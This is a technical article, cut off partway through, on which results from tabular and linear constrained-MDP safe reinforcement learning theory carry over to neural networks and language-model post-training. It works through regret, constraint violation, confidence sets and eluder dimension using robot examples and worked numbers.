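# What transfers from tabular safe reinforcement learning theory to large neural networks

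## What are the ideas, and what would it mean for them to transfer?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do, both during and after learning. Theorists have proved that an agent can start with no knowledge of its surroundings, work towards the best permissible behaviour, and keep its expected harm within a fixed limit throughout. Most of these proofs concern problems small enough to write out as a table, or problems with a simple linear structure. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this substantial literature with the newer work on deep neural networks. Today's language models are deep networks with billions of parameters, and it is not obvious how much of the older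 theory applies to them.

### A robot with a budget of collisions

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a hospital. At each step it is in some state (where it stands, what is in front of it) and chooses an action (move, turn, wait). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The robot earns reward for delivering parcels quickly. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one delivery, lasting at most H steps.

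A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, attaches a cost to each step as well, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and sets a budget τ. As Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state the problem, the agent must

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ,

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode and V_c(π) its expected total cost.

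Suppose the robot has two routes. The busy corridor earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.4 collisions per trip on average. The long way round earns 6 and causes none. With a budget of 0.2 collisions per trip, always taking the corridor is too dangerous, and always taking the long way wastes reward. The best the robot can do is choose a route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, for an expected reward of 8 and an average of exactly 0.2 collisions. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without any randomness, but a CMDP may not, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) stresses.

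A learning robot does not know these numbers, and its regret is the reward it loses while learning them. Over K episodes, regret is the sum of V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k), where π* is the best policy that meets the constraint and π_k is the policy the robot used in episode k. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than K. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so a hundred times as many episodes cut the average loss to a tenth.

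Constraint violation is the matching sum for cost, and it can be defined in two ways. One can add up V_c(π_k) − τ with its sign, or add up only the positive values. Suppose a robot takes the corridor on odd days and the long way on even days. Its rewards average 8 and its costs average 0.2, so its regret and its signed violation are both zero. Yet its policy on every odd day has twice the permitted cost, and counting only the excesses gives a violation of 10 over a hundred deliveries. Efroni and colleagues call the offsetting in the signed sum "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing the car in the one before. They use the stricter sums, which they call strong regret, for both reward and constraints, and so does *Near-Constant Strong Violation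 and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026).

### Safe on average, safe every time

The stricter sum still allows crashes, because the constraint limits a policy's expected cost and does not forbid a crash on any particular trip. Over a hundred deliveries, the coin-tossing robot has 20 collisions in expectation, exactly as many as the alternating robot, yet it counts as perfectly safe in every episode.

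Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The differences that matter most show up in the robot:

| What the limit applies to | Condition | The coin-tossing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, averaged over learning | mean of V_c(π_k) ≤ 0.2 | passes |
| Expected cost of each episode's policy | V_c(π_k) ≤ 0.2 for every k | passes |
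| Chance of any collision during a trip | probability ≤ 0.2 | passes |
| Every step of every trip | no collision, with probability 1 | fails |

The robot passes the third test because the chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the expected number of collisions. However, a low chance of collision does not guarantee a low expected number. A robot that hits ten things on one trip in ten, and nothing on the other nine, has a collision probability of 0.1 but an expected cost of 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but the two limits are not equivalent.

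The right limit depends on the harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that may be ruined if it exceeds its torque limit once. For a drone's battery, a limit at every step would be needlessly strict, since a burst of high consumption does no damage if the battery lasts the flight. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses that case to argue for limits per episode. There is more agreement about when an agent must be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) treats it as central that an agent may perform poorly while learning but must stay safe in every episode.

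Learning a policy that stays within its budget takes more data than learning one that may exceed it slightly. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give bounds for both cases in a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If the learned policy may exceed the budget by a small ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice. If it may not exceed the budget at all, their bound becomes SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. For trips of 20 steps and a ζ of 0.2, the slack on the robot's long route, the second bound is 10,000 times the first, ignoring constants and logarithms.

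### Tables, features and networks

In a tabular problem every pair of state and action has its own entry, and the agent counts its visits to each. The count is what turns experience into a guarantee. Liu and Zhou's 2021 paper puts a margin of error around each estimated cost, of width

β = √(Z/N), with Z = log(16S²AHK/δ),

where N is the number of earlier visits to that pair at that step of the episode and δ is the probability of error the designer accepts. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 5%, Z is about 28.6. After 100 visits the margin is 0.53, and after 10,000 it is 0.05. After a single visit it is 5.3, which is useless, because a cost lies between 0 and 1 anyway.

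If the robot has a camera and the state is the image, no two images match in every pixel, so N never rises above one and the margin stays at 5.3 however long the robot drives. The formula is still true but no longer informative, because the robot never treats what it learned in one doorway as evidence about the next.

Linear models avoid this by describing each state-action pair with d known features φ, such as speed, distance to the nearest person and passage width, and assuming that rewards, costs or transitions are linear functions of them. The width of the margin then depends on √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all visits so far, plus a small constant on the diagonal. If each pair has its own feature, this reduces to roughly 1/√N, as in the tabular formula. With shared features, a new doorway can have a narrow margin on the first visit if it resembles earlier ones. Kitamura and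 colleagues prove a regret bound for this setting that grows with d and H but does not depend on the number of states.

In exchange, the linear setting requires prior knowledge. Someone must supply the right features, and the linear relation must actually hold. The agent also needs a safe starting point. Kitamura and colleagues assume a policy that satisfies the constraint by a known margin, while *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025), which imposes a limit at every step, requires a known safe action in every state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* does not assume linearity, but its analysis still requires a known bound on how complicated the dynamics can be.

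A neural network is attractive because it learns features from raw images or text, so nobody has to supply them. But the features keep changing throughout training, so a matrix Λ that the agent built from earlier features no longer measures what the network has learned. Freezing every layer of a language model except the last, however, leaves a linear model on fixed features, and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) cites some evidence that fine-tuning a deep model behaves much like this. The paper offers the linear case as a starting point for understanding the general one, which seems the right weight to give it.

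### A language model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, so it is a policy π(y | x), with the prompt as state and the response as action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the usual training set-up is much simpler than a robot's. Prompts come from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the whole response gets a single score, so an episode is one step long. In a longer conversation, the state is everything written so far, and each new message extends it. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) formulates the process this way.

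Within a single response the transitions are known, as Foster and colleagues note, because writing a word appends it to the text. The agent has no unknown dynamics to estimate, which removes a large part of what the robot had to learn, though a model that browses the web or runs code faces unknown dynamics again. The number of actions, however, is a problem for the theory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments a model writes in, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. A state that contains the whole conversation so far also cannot recur within that conversation, so visit counts are useless here.

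No one has a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model, a network whose scores predict those choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, in which the model predicts that people will prefer a response scoring one point higher than another 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the model from which this training started.

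Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's mean and spread, making above-average responses more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that this avoids training a second large network to predict the expected score.

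None of these objectives contains a cost budget. One can add a budget by treating helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost, and Wachi and colleagues point to Safe RLHF as a method that balances the two. But *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that earlier guarantees for such training cover the constraint on average, and that none explicitly covers each intermediate policy. As with the alternating robot, individual policies could violate the constraint even when the average satisfies it.

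### Distance and coverage

The penalty for departing from the reference policy is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If training moves both probabilities to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If training raises the probability of B to 1, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.30. Both values are the same whether B is a better answer or a dangerous one.

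Coverage is about whether the policy that supplies the data ever produces the responses a good policy would give. If B is the best response, it takes ten samples on average from the reference policy to see it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response, averaged over prompts. Foster and colleagues use the largest ratio between the target policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. If the target policy always answers B, that ratio is also ten. Under both definitions, a small number means good coverage.

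The coverage number grows much faster than the divergence as B becomes less likely under the reference policy. If the reference policy had given B one chance in a thousand, the coverage number would rise from 10 to 1,000, while the divergence of the policy that always answers B would rise only from 2.3 to 6.9. If B is the dangerous response, a thousand samples from that reference policy would contain about one example of it to learn from.

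### Four ideas, and three ways to survive

The proofs use four ideas. A confidence set contains every model of the world that is consistent with the data, and is wide enough to include the true one with a stated probability. Optimism means acting as if uncertain options had the best reward the set allows, so the agent explores them. Pessimism means acting as if they had the worst cost the set allows, so the agent avoids harm it has not ruled out. A baseline policy is one the designer knows in advance to meet the constraint, and the agent can follow it until it has learned enough to do better.

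Each of these ideas can transfer to a large network in one of three ways. In the best case, the guarantee transfers because the theorem's assumptions hold for the network. In the second case, the algorithm transfers without the guarantee. The training procedure still approximates the quantity in the proof, such as the possible error in a predicted cost, but nobody has proved how good the approximation is, and only experiments can show whether it is good enough. In the third case, only the motivation transfers. "Be careful where you know little" is sound advice for any system, but it doesn't establish a bound, and two engineers can follow it in entirely different ways.

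Huang and colleagues give PPO and its predecessor TRPO as an example of successful borrowing. Both drew directly on update rules and improvement guarantees from the theory of the early 2000s, and PPO was for years the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback. Borrowing has been less successful in a safety example, constrained policy optimisation, which is a well-known method for training networks under a cost budget. Efroni and colleagues describe it as a practical form of conservative exploration, in which an agent must never do much worse than a baseline policy. In the practical form, the baseline is whatever policy the last update produced. The algorithm is still recognisable, but the original guarantee depended on knowing in advance that the baseline was safe, and here nobody knows that.

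Performance matters as well as the guarantee. Efroni and colleagues also remark that the conservative methods with the strong guarantees perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious. A robot that always takes the long way round satisfies its constraint, but it never learns that it could have used the corridor half the time.

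## How does a tabular algorithm learn without breaking its constraint?

Liu and colleagues introduced OptPess-LP in 2021. It starts from a baseline policy, such as the robot's long way round, and departs from it only as far as the data allow. It is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, so an action it has little data on looks worth trying but also counts heavily against the budget.

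The baseline policy π⁰ has a known expected cost c⁰ below the budget τ. The difference τ − c⁰ is the safety margin, which is 0.2 for the delivery robot. Both the safety test and the speed of learning depend on this margin.

### OptPess-LP step by step

Before each episode the algorithm does the following.

1. **Count visits.** For every state s, action a and step h of the episode, it counts the earlier visits N and averages what happened there. This gives an estimated reward r̂, an estimated cost ĉ and estimated probabilities P̂ for the next state.
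2. **Compute the confidence radius.** This is β = √(Z/N), the margin of error from the previous section. The same radius covers the reward, the cost and the probability of each next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate is ever wrong by more than its radius.
3. **Raise the rewards.** The optimistic reward is r̂ + (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰))β.
4. **Raise the costs.** The pessimistic cost is ĉ + (1 + SH)β.
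5. **Test the baseline.** The algorithm computes the expected cost of π⁰ using the pessimistic costs and P̂. If the result is (τ + c⁰)/2 or more, it runs π⁰ for another episode and collects more data.
6. **Otherwise, solve a linear program.** Among all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, the algorithm picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, and runs it for one episode.

Step 6 needs a linear program because the usual method, dynamic programming, works backwards and picks the best action in each state separately. This fails under a budget because the acceptable cost in one state depends on the cost the policy incurs in others. The linear program instead solves for the probabilities q(s, a, h) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem is linear. Dividing q(s, a, h)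 by the total probability of being in s at step h gives the policy.

### Why every episode is safe

The penalty (1 + SH)β covers two sources of error. The estimated cost of an action can be too low by at most β. The estimated probability of each of the S next states can also be wrong by at most β, and landing in a different state changes the remaining cost by at most H, so these errors can lower the cost estimate by at most another SHβ. So if all the estimates are within their radii, a policy's pessimistic cost is never below its true cost.

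Liu and colleagues prove that this inequality holds for all policies at once. That matters because the linear program selects its policy based on the data, and would tend to select one whose cost is underestimated in that data. Since the inequality covers every policy, any policy with a pessimistic cost of at most τ meets the constraint.

Proving that the agent also learns is harder. In an ordinary optimistic algorithm, the best policy is always among the candidates, so the chosen policy must look at least as good as the best one really is. Here the best policy π* usually fails the pessimistic test at first. The proof gets round this by considering a mixture, which follows π* with probability γ and the baseline otherwise. If g is the amount by which the pessimistic cost of π* exceeds its true cost, the mixture passes the test with some γ of at least

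(τ − c⁰) / (τ − c⁰ + 2g).

With a margin of 2 and g = 4, the mixture can follow π* at least 20% of the time. With a margin of 0.2, the guaranteed share falls to 2.4%. The large factor 1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰) in the optimistic reward makes up for this by raising the mixture's estimated reward to at least the true reward of π*, so the usual argument works again.

### The theorem and the safety margin

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP runs meets the constraint, and its regret over K episodes is at most of order

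H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c⁰) + H⁵S³A / min{(τ − c⁰)², τ − c⁰},

ignoring constants and logarithms. The part that grows with √K comes from estimation errors while the agent explores. The other part comes mainly from the episodes it spends on the baseline.

Most of the assumptions are needed to make the radius valid. The agent can only count visits if there are finitely many states and actions. Its averages only approach the true values if rewards, costs and transitions follow the same probabilities in every episode. The formula for β comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires noise without heavy tails. Because costs are between 0 and 1, the remaining cost never exceeds H.

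The agent starts with a safe baseline policy because in the first episode it has no data and no policy passes the pessimistic test. The algorithm uses the baseline's cost c⁰ both in the test for leaving the baseline and in the optimistic reward. Liu and colleagues show that the agent need not know c⁰ exactly. It can run the baseline until it has a good enough upper bound, and using that bound in place of c⁰ at most doubles the factor 1/(τ − c⁰). But someone must still guarantee that the baseline is strictly safe.

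A small margin makes the bound worse at both stages. Before the agent can leave the baseline, it must estimate the baseline's cost to within half the margin. The confidence radius shrinks like 1/√N after N visits, so halving the margin quadruples the number of visits needed. After that, a small margin leaves little room in the budget for actions of uncertain cost. The agent needs a larger reward bonus to explore those actions, and a larger bonus also means larger errors in its reward estimates.

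### A worked example

Take a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, a budget of 4, a baseline with cost 2, and δ = 0.05. This is a tiny problem with a generous margin. Suppose the agent has K = 10⁸ episodes. Then

Z = ln(16 × 10² × 4 × 10 × 10⁸ / 0.05) = ln(1.28 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32.5.

The penalty on each cost is (1 + 10 × 10)β = 101β. Suppose also that the estimates are accurate and that the baseline has visited each of its state-action pairs equally often. Over ten steps its pessimistic cost is then 2 + 1,010β. The agent may leave the baseline when this falls below 3, so β must be less than 1/1,010, which means

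N > 1,010² × 32.48 ≈ 33.1 million.

The agent needs that many visits to every pair the baseline uses, at every step of the episode. If the baseline is always in the same state at a given step and always chooses the same action there, this takes 33 million episodes, a third of the total. If it is equally likely to be in any of the ten states, this takes 331 million, so the agent runs the baseline for all 100 million episodes. A longer run would help, because Z grows only logarithmically with K. With a billion episodes, the agent in the second case would start to explore after about 355 million.

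Even then, the agent would explore very little. The formula treats an untried action as if N were 1, so β is 5.7 and the pessimistic cost of taking the action once is about 576, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. When the agent leaves the baseline, it has one unit of pessimistic budget to spare, so it can try such an action in only about one episode in 575.

Liu and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work and did not tune them for use. The 33 million comes from this proof, and an agent could learn the problem from far less data. But the algorithm is also cautious in practice when run as published. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) tested it on problems about as small as this one, including a video-streaming task with 21 states and 2 actions. OptPess-LP never broke the constraint, but it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches, and its regret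 kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. Dileep Kalathil is an author of both papers, so the test is unlikely to be biased against OptPess-LP.

### Methods that allow some violation

OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, is optimistic about costs as well as rewards. It assumes the most favourable transitions and costs consistent with the data, so an untried action looks safe until the agent has tried it. It needs no baseline policy and explores from the start, but its policies can exceed the budget by roughly the size of the remaining uncertainty, which after k episodes is proportional to 1/√k. The sum of 1/√k over K episodes is about 2√K, so both the regret and the total violation grow like √K. When Bura and colleagues ran OptCMDP on the streaming task, it learned fastest of the algorithms they tried but violated the constraint substantially.

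OptPess-PrimalDual, also from Liu and colleagues, is a compromise for an agent that knows a safe policy with cost c⁰ exists but not which policy it is. It estimates costs optimistically, as OptCMDP does, but aims for a stricter budget of τ − ε_k in episode k. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. This needs only dynamic programming, so it takes much less computation than solving a linear program. After each episode, the algorithm adds the estimated cost plus ε_k minus τ to λ, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

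The reduction ε_k shrinks roughly like 1/√k, so its sum grows like √K. Liu and colleagues set ε_k just large enough to cancel the √K growth in violation, so total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. The algorithm's regret has the same √K term as that of OptPess-LP.

The constant can be enormous. In the worked example, ε_k takes about 40 billion episodes to fall to half the safety margin, and the bound on violation includes 6 units of cost for each of those episodes, or 240 billion units. An agent that violated the constraint as much as possible in all of the 100 million episodes would exceed the budget by only 600 million units.

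The constant also applies only to the signed sum, in which cautious episodes offset violations, as they did for the robot that alternated between routes. The proof for OptPess-PrimalDual relies on this, because ε_k makes later policies stricter to offset earlier violations. OptPess-LP has no violations to offset, since each of its policies passes the test before the agent runs it.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that addresses the stricter sum directly. FlexDOME reduces the budget by an amount that shrinks no faster than the errors of each episode, so later episodes do not have to compensate for earlier ones. The total of all excesses then grows at most logarithmically, and the agent doesn't need to know a safe policy. However, regret over K episodes is of order K^(5/6). For 10⁸ episodes that is about 4.6 million,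 compared with 10,000 for √K, ignoring all other factors.

### Tighter bounds

Bura and colleagues designed DOPE to spend less time on the baseline. Like OptPess-LP, it uses optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs, but it also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities within the confidence set, which encourages exploration. Its penalty for uncertain transitions is also smaller. OptPess-LP allows an error of β in the probability of every next state. But the probabilities sum to one, so most of them must be small when there are many states, and an estimate of a small probability has a small error. These smaller errors add up to a total proportional to √S instead of S, which improves the regret bound by a factor of √S. The number of visits needed to leave the baseline grows with the square of the penalty, so it can fall by a factor of up to S, which is ten in the worked example.

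In the experiments, DOPE met the constraint in every episode, and its regret reached √K growth much sooner than that of OptPess-LP. The baselines in the main comparison used only a fifth of the budget, leaving a comfortable margin. When Bura and colleagues tried less cautious baselines, regret fell slightly, even though the bound gets worse as the margin shrinks. A less cautious baseline can earn more reward while the agent relies on it, which a worst-case bound doesn't reflect.

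Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found and repaired a small flaw in DOPE's proof. The argument for leaving the baseline requires that the penalty never rise as data arrive, but it can. Their algorithm, DOPE+, has a regret bound smaller by a factor of √H, where H is the length of an episode. This is possible because uncertainty about the remaining cost is limited over a whole episode, whereas earlier proofs allowed it to be as large as possible at every step. If the safety margin is proportional to H, the new bound is within a factor of √S of the best that any algorithm can achieve.

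| Algorithm | What the agent knows in advance | Regret, without constants and logarithms | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | no safe policy | H²√(S²AK) | H²√(S²AK), counting every excess |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost c⁰ of some safe policy | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰) | constant, as a signed sum |
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy and c⁰ | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰) | none |
| DOPE | a safe policy and c⁰ | H³√(S²AK)/(τ − c⁰) | none |
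| DOPE+ | a safe policy and c⁰ | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/(τ − c⁰) | none |

The table shows only the terms that dominate when K is very large. The bounds for OptCMDP follow Bura et al. and Yu et al. Liu et al. count possible transitions more loosely and get S³ under the square root.

DOPE+ has the best bound in the table, but with its published constants it would be far slower than OptPess-LP to leave the baseline. Its cost penalty contains a term 10⁴H²S²(ln(HSAK/δ))²/N, which the table omits because it shrinks quickly as visits accumulate. In the worked example, that term alone keeps the baseline's pessimistic cost above the budget until each pair has had roughly 380 billion visits.

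### How much of the waiting is necessary?

An agent can avoid the long initial wait by randomising. Stradi and colleagues used this approach in 2025 in an algorithm called S-OPS, and Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, sharpened its analysis. If w is a pessimistic bound on the cost of a new policy, and w is above the budget, the agent runs the baseline with probability

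(w − τ) / (w − c⁰)

and the new policy otherwise. They also cap w at H, since no episode can cost more than that. In the worked example w is at most 10, so the agent runs the baseline three quarters of the time and the new policy one quarter. The expected cost is at most 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, exactly the budget, and the agent can explore from the first episode.

Like the coin-tossing robot, the agent is safe only in expectation, and a quarter of the episodes may have a cost as high as 10. If that is acceptable, the wait of 33 million visits came from OptPess-LP and its constants rather than from the safety requirement.

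A small margin slows learning down, whatever the algorithm. If the baseline's cost were 3.8 instead of 2, the agent could run an unknown policy in only 3% of episodes. Zuo and Stradi distinguish the baseline's margin, d, from the largest margin any policy attains, ρ. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a large margin, mixing each candidate with the baseline to stay safe. The search stops when a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's margin reaches half of an optimistic estimate of ρ. The agent then uses this policy as its new baseline. Ignoring other factors, the regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), compared with √K/d for S-OPS. With K = 10⁸, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, these expressions equal about 100,000 and a million. The result holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs follow fixed probabilities.

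Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better than this by more than logarithmic factors. To show that the term 1/(dρ) is unavoidable, they construct two problems with the same baseline and the same two attractive actions, but with the costs of those actions swapped. Until the agent knows which problem it faces, it must act safely in both, so it can try the two actions with a combined probability of only about d/ρ. Each trial of one of these actions gives information of order ρ², so an episode gives about dρ on average, and the agent needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the problems apart. With the margins above, that is about a thousand episodes, during which the agent mostly runs the baseline.

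Other recent work relaxes the safety requirement. Liu, Li and Yang show that if the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, learning takes no more episodes than in a problem with no constraint, up to constants and logarithms. Their stricter result allows no violation by the policy the algorithm returns at the end, but the policies it runs while learning may exceed the budget. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that does not know the budget itself, such as a self-driving car on roads with unfamiliar rules. The agent estimates the budget from noisy observations, and both regret and violation grow like √K, as they do for OptCMDP with a known budget.

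### From states to features

All of these tabular bounds grow with the number of states. OPDOP, a 2021 algorithm by Ding and colleagues for the linear setting, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and enforces the budget with a Lagrange multiplier. Liu and colleagues report that its regret and violation are both of order dH³√K, where d is now the number of features. This bound does not depend on the number of states, so with 50 features it is the same for a thousand states as for a billion.

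With one feature per state-action pair, the worked example would have d = 40 and a linear bound of 40H³√K. Analysing the same algorithm directly for tables gives S√A·H³√K, or 20H³√K, which is half the linear bound. Features help when there are far fewer of them than pairs. But with d = 50, H = 10 and K = 10⁸, the linear bound is still 5 × 10⁸ before constants and logarithms, half the largest possible regret.

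Like OptCMDP, OPDOP allows violations. An agent with no experience cannot tell from features alone which actions are safe, so it still needs a baseline policy to avoid violations in every episode, as in the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues. The safety proof also needs error bounds that hold for every policy at once, which are much harder to obtain when a neural network learns the features.

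## Can a neural network have a valid confidence set?

A confidence set is valid if it contains the true model with the stated probability. Validity alone is easy to achieve. For example, it is always true that every cost lies between 0 and 1, but the delivery robot can never safely leave its baseline policy using only that fact. A useful set must also shrink as data arrive, and a program must be able to compute it. Confidence sets for tabular models meet all of these conditions, and those for linear models largely do. For neural networks, theorists can write down a valid set, but it may need far more data to shrink than anyone could collect, and nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Practitioners use substitutes that are quick to compute but have not been proven valid for the networks they train.

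### From counts to ellipsoids

For a table, the confidence interval is computed from visit counts, as in OptPess-LP. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) derives an interval for this case that holds simultaneously at every step of learning. With four actions, costs between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 0.19 after 100 trials of an action and 0.02 after 10,000.

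In the linear setting, an action has a feature vector h and its expected cost is θᵀh for some unknown vector θ. The confidence set contains every θ that satisfies

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β,

where θ̂ is the regularised least-squares estimate and Σ is the sum of hhᵀ over past trials plus the identity matrix. This set is an ellipsoid, long in directions with little data and short in directions with a lot. The estimated cost of an action is then wrong by at most √β · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h). Added to a reward, this margin is called the elliptical bonus.

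Suppose the robot's two features are speed and crowding. It has made 99 trips with h = (1, 0), fast through empty corridors, and 3 trips with h = (0, 1), slow through crowded ones. Then Σ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula for β is

√β = R√(2 log(√det Σ / δ)) + S,

where R measures the noise and S is a known limit on the length of θ. With R = ½, S = 1 and δ = 5%, √β is 2.73.

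| Action | hᵀΣ⁻¹h | Margin on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and empty, (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Slow and crowded, (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Fairly fast and crowded, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.16 | 1.10 |

The formula gives a margin for the third action even though the robot has never tried it. After 10,000 trips of each of the first two kinds and none of the third, all three margins are 0.035.

The proof must account for a learning agent choosing its own data. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) explains that the textbook ellipsoid is valid only when the inputs are fixed in advance. For example, a robot that avoids a corridor after one unlucky collision never corrects its estimate of that corridor. The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues holds for any rule that uses past results to choose the next trial.

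The interval does not allow for a wrong model. Suppose each feature alone adds 0.1 per unit to the expected cost, but speed in a crowd adds a further 0.8 times the product of the two features. The robot's 20,000 trips give no evidence of this extra cost, because one of the two features was zero on every trip. The linear model predicts a cost of 0.14 for the untried action, give or take 0.035, but the true cost is 0.52. More trips of the same kinds would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

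### A confidence set for any class of functions

A neural network could represent the product, so it is natural to replace the linear functions with the class of all functions that a given network can compute. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) describes the standard construction. Let f̂ be the function in the class that best fits the data. The confidence set contains every function f in the class for which the sum of (f(x) − f̂(x))² over past inputs x is at most β. The set's width at a new input is the largest difference between any two members' values at that input. For linear functions, this set is essentially the ellipsoid again.

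With a suitable β, the set is valid if the true function belongs to the class and f̂ is the best fit, but gradient descent does not guarantee the best fit. Computing the width at an input would also require finding the two weight settings that disagree most there, among all those that fit the data about equally well. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set and notes that optimising over it is difficult without further assumptions. Even when the set is an ellipsoid, choosing the best action optimistically is NP-hard in general.

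How fast the confidence set shrinks depends on the eluder dimension of the function class. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which every input is a surprise. An input is a surprise if some function in the class differs from the true function by more than ε on that input, even though its total squared error on all earlier inputs is at most ε².

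A table with 400 entries has an eluder dimension of at most 400, since the learner has nothing more to learn about an entry once it knows the value. For linear functions of d features, the dimension is of order d·log(R/ε), where R limits the size of the weights. Once the learner has seen inputs in every direction, the linear functions that still fit the data differ little on new inputs.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) relies on the same quantity for constrained problems. It bounds the average width of a confidence set after N independent samples by roughly 4√(γD/N) plus smaller terms, where D is the eluder dimension and γ is the squared disagreement allowed on past data. With γ = 10 and a million samples, the bound is about 0.13 when D = 100, but about 126 when D = 10⁸, which is useless for a cost between 0 and 1.

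### Needles in a haystack

Unfortunately, even the simplest neural networks have an enormous eluder dimension. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, and Li and colleagues proved this independently, using a single ReLU unit. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a unit vector u in d dimensions and the function

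f_u(x) = max(0, uᵀx − (1 − ε)).

On the unit sphere, f_u is zero everywhere except in a small cap around u, where it rises to a peak of ε. Only samples close to u can reveal this peak.

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, and take many directions far enough apart that each needle is zero at the peaks of the others. The learner tests the directions one by one and always observes zero. The needle at the next direction also fits all of these observations, so the next value could still be ε. This is true of every direction, so the eluder dimension is at least about the number of directions.

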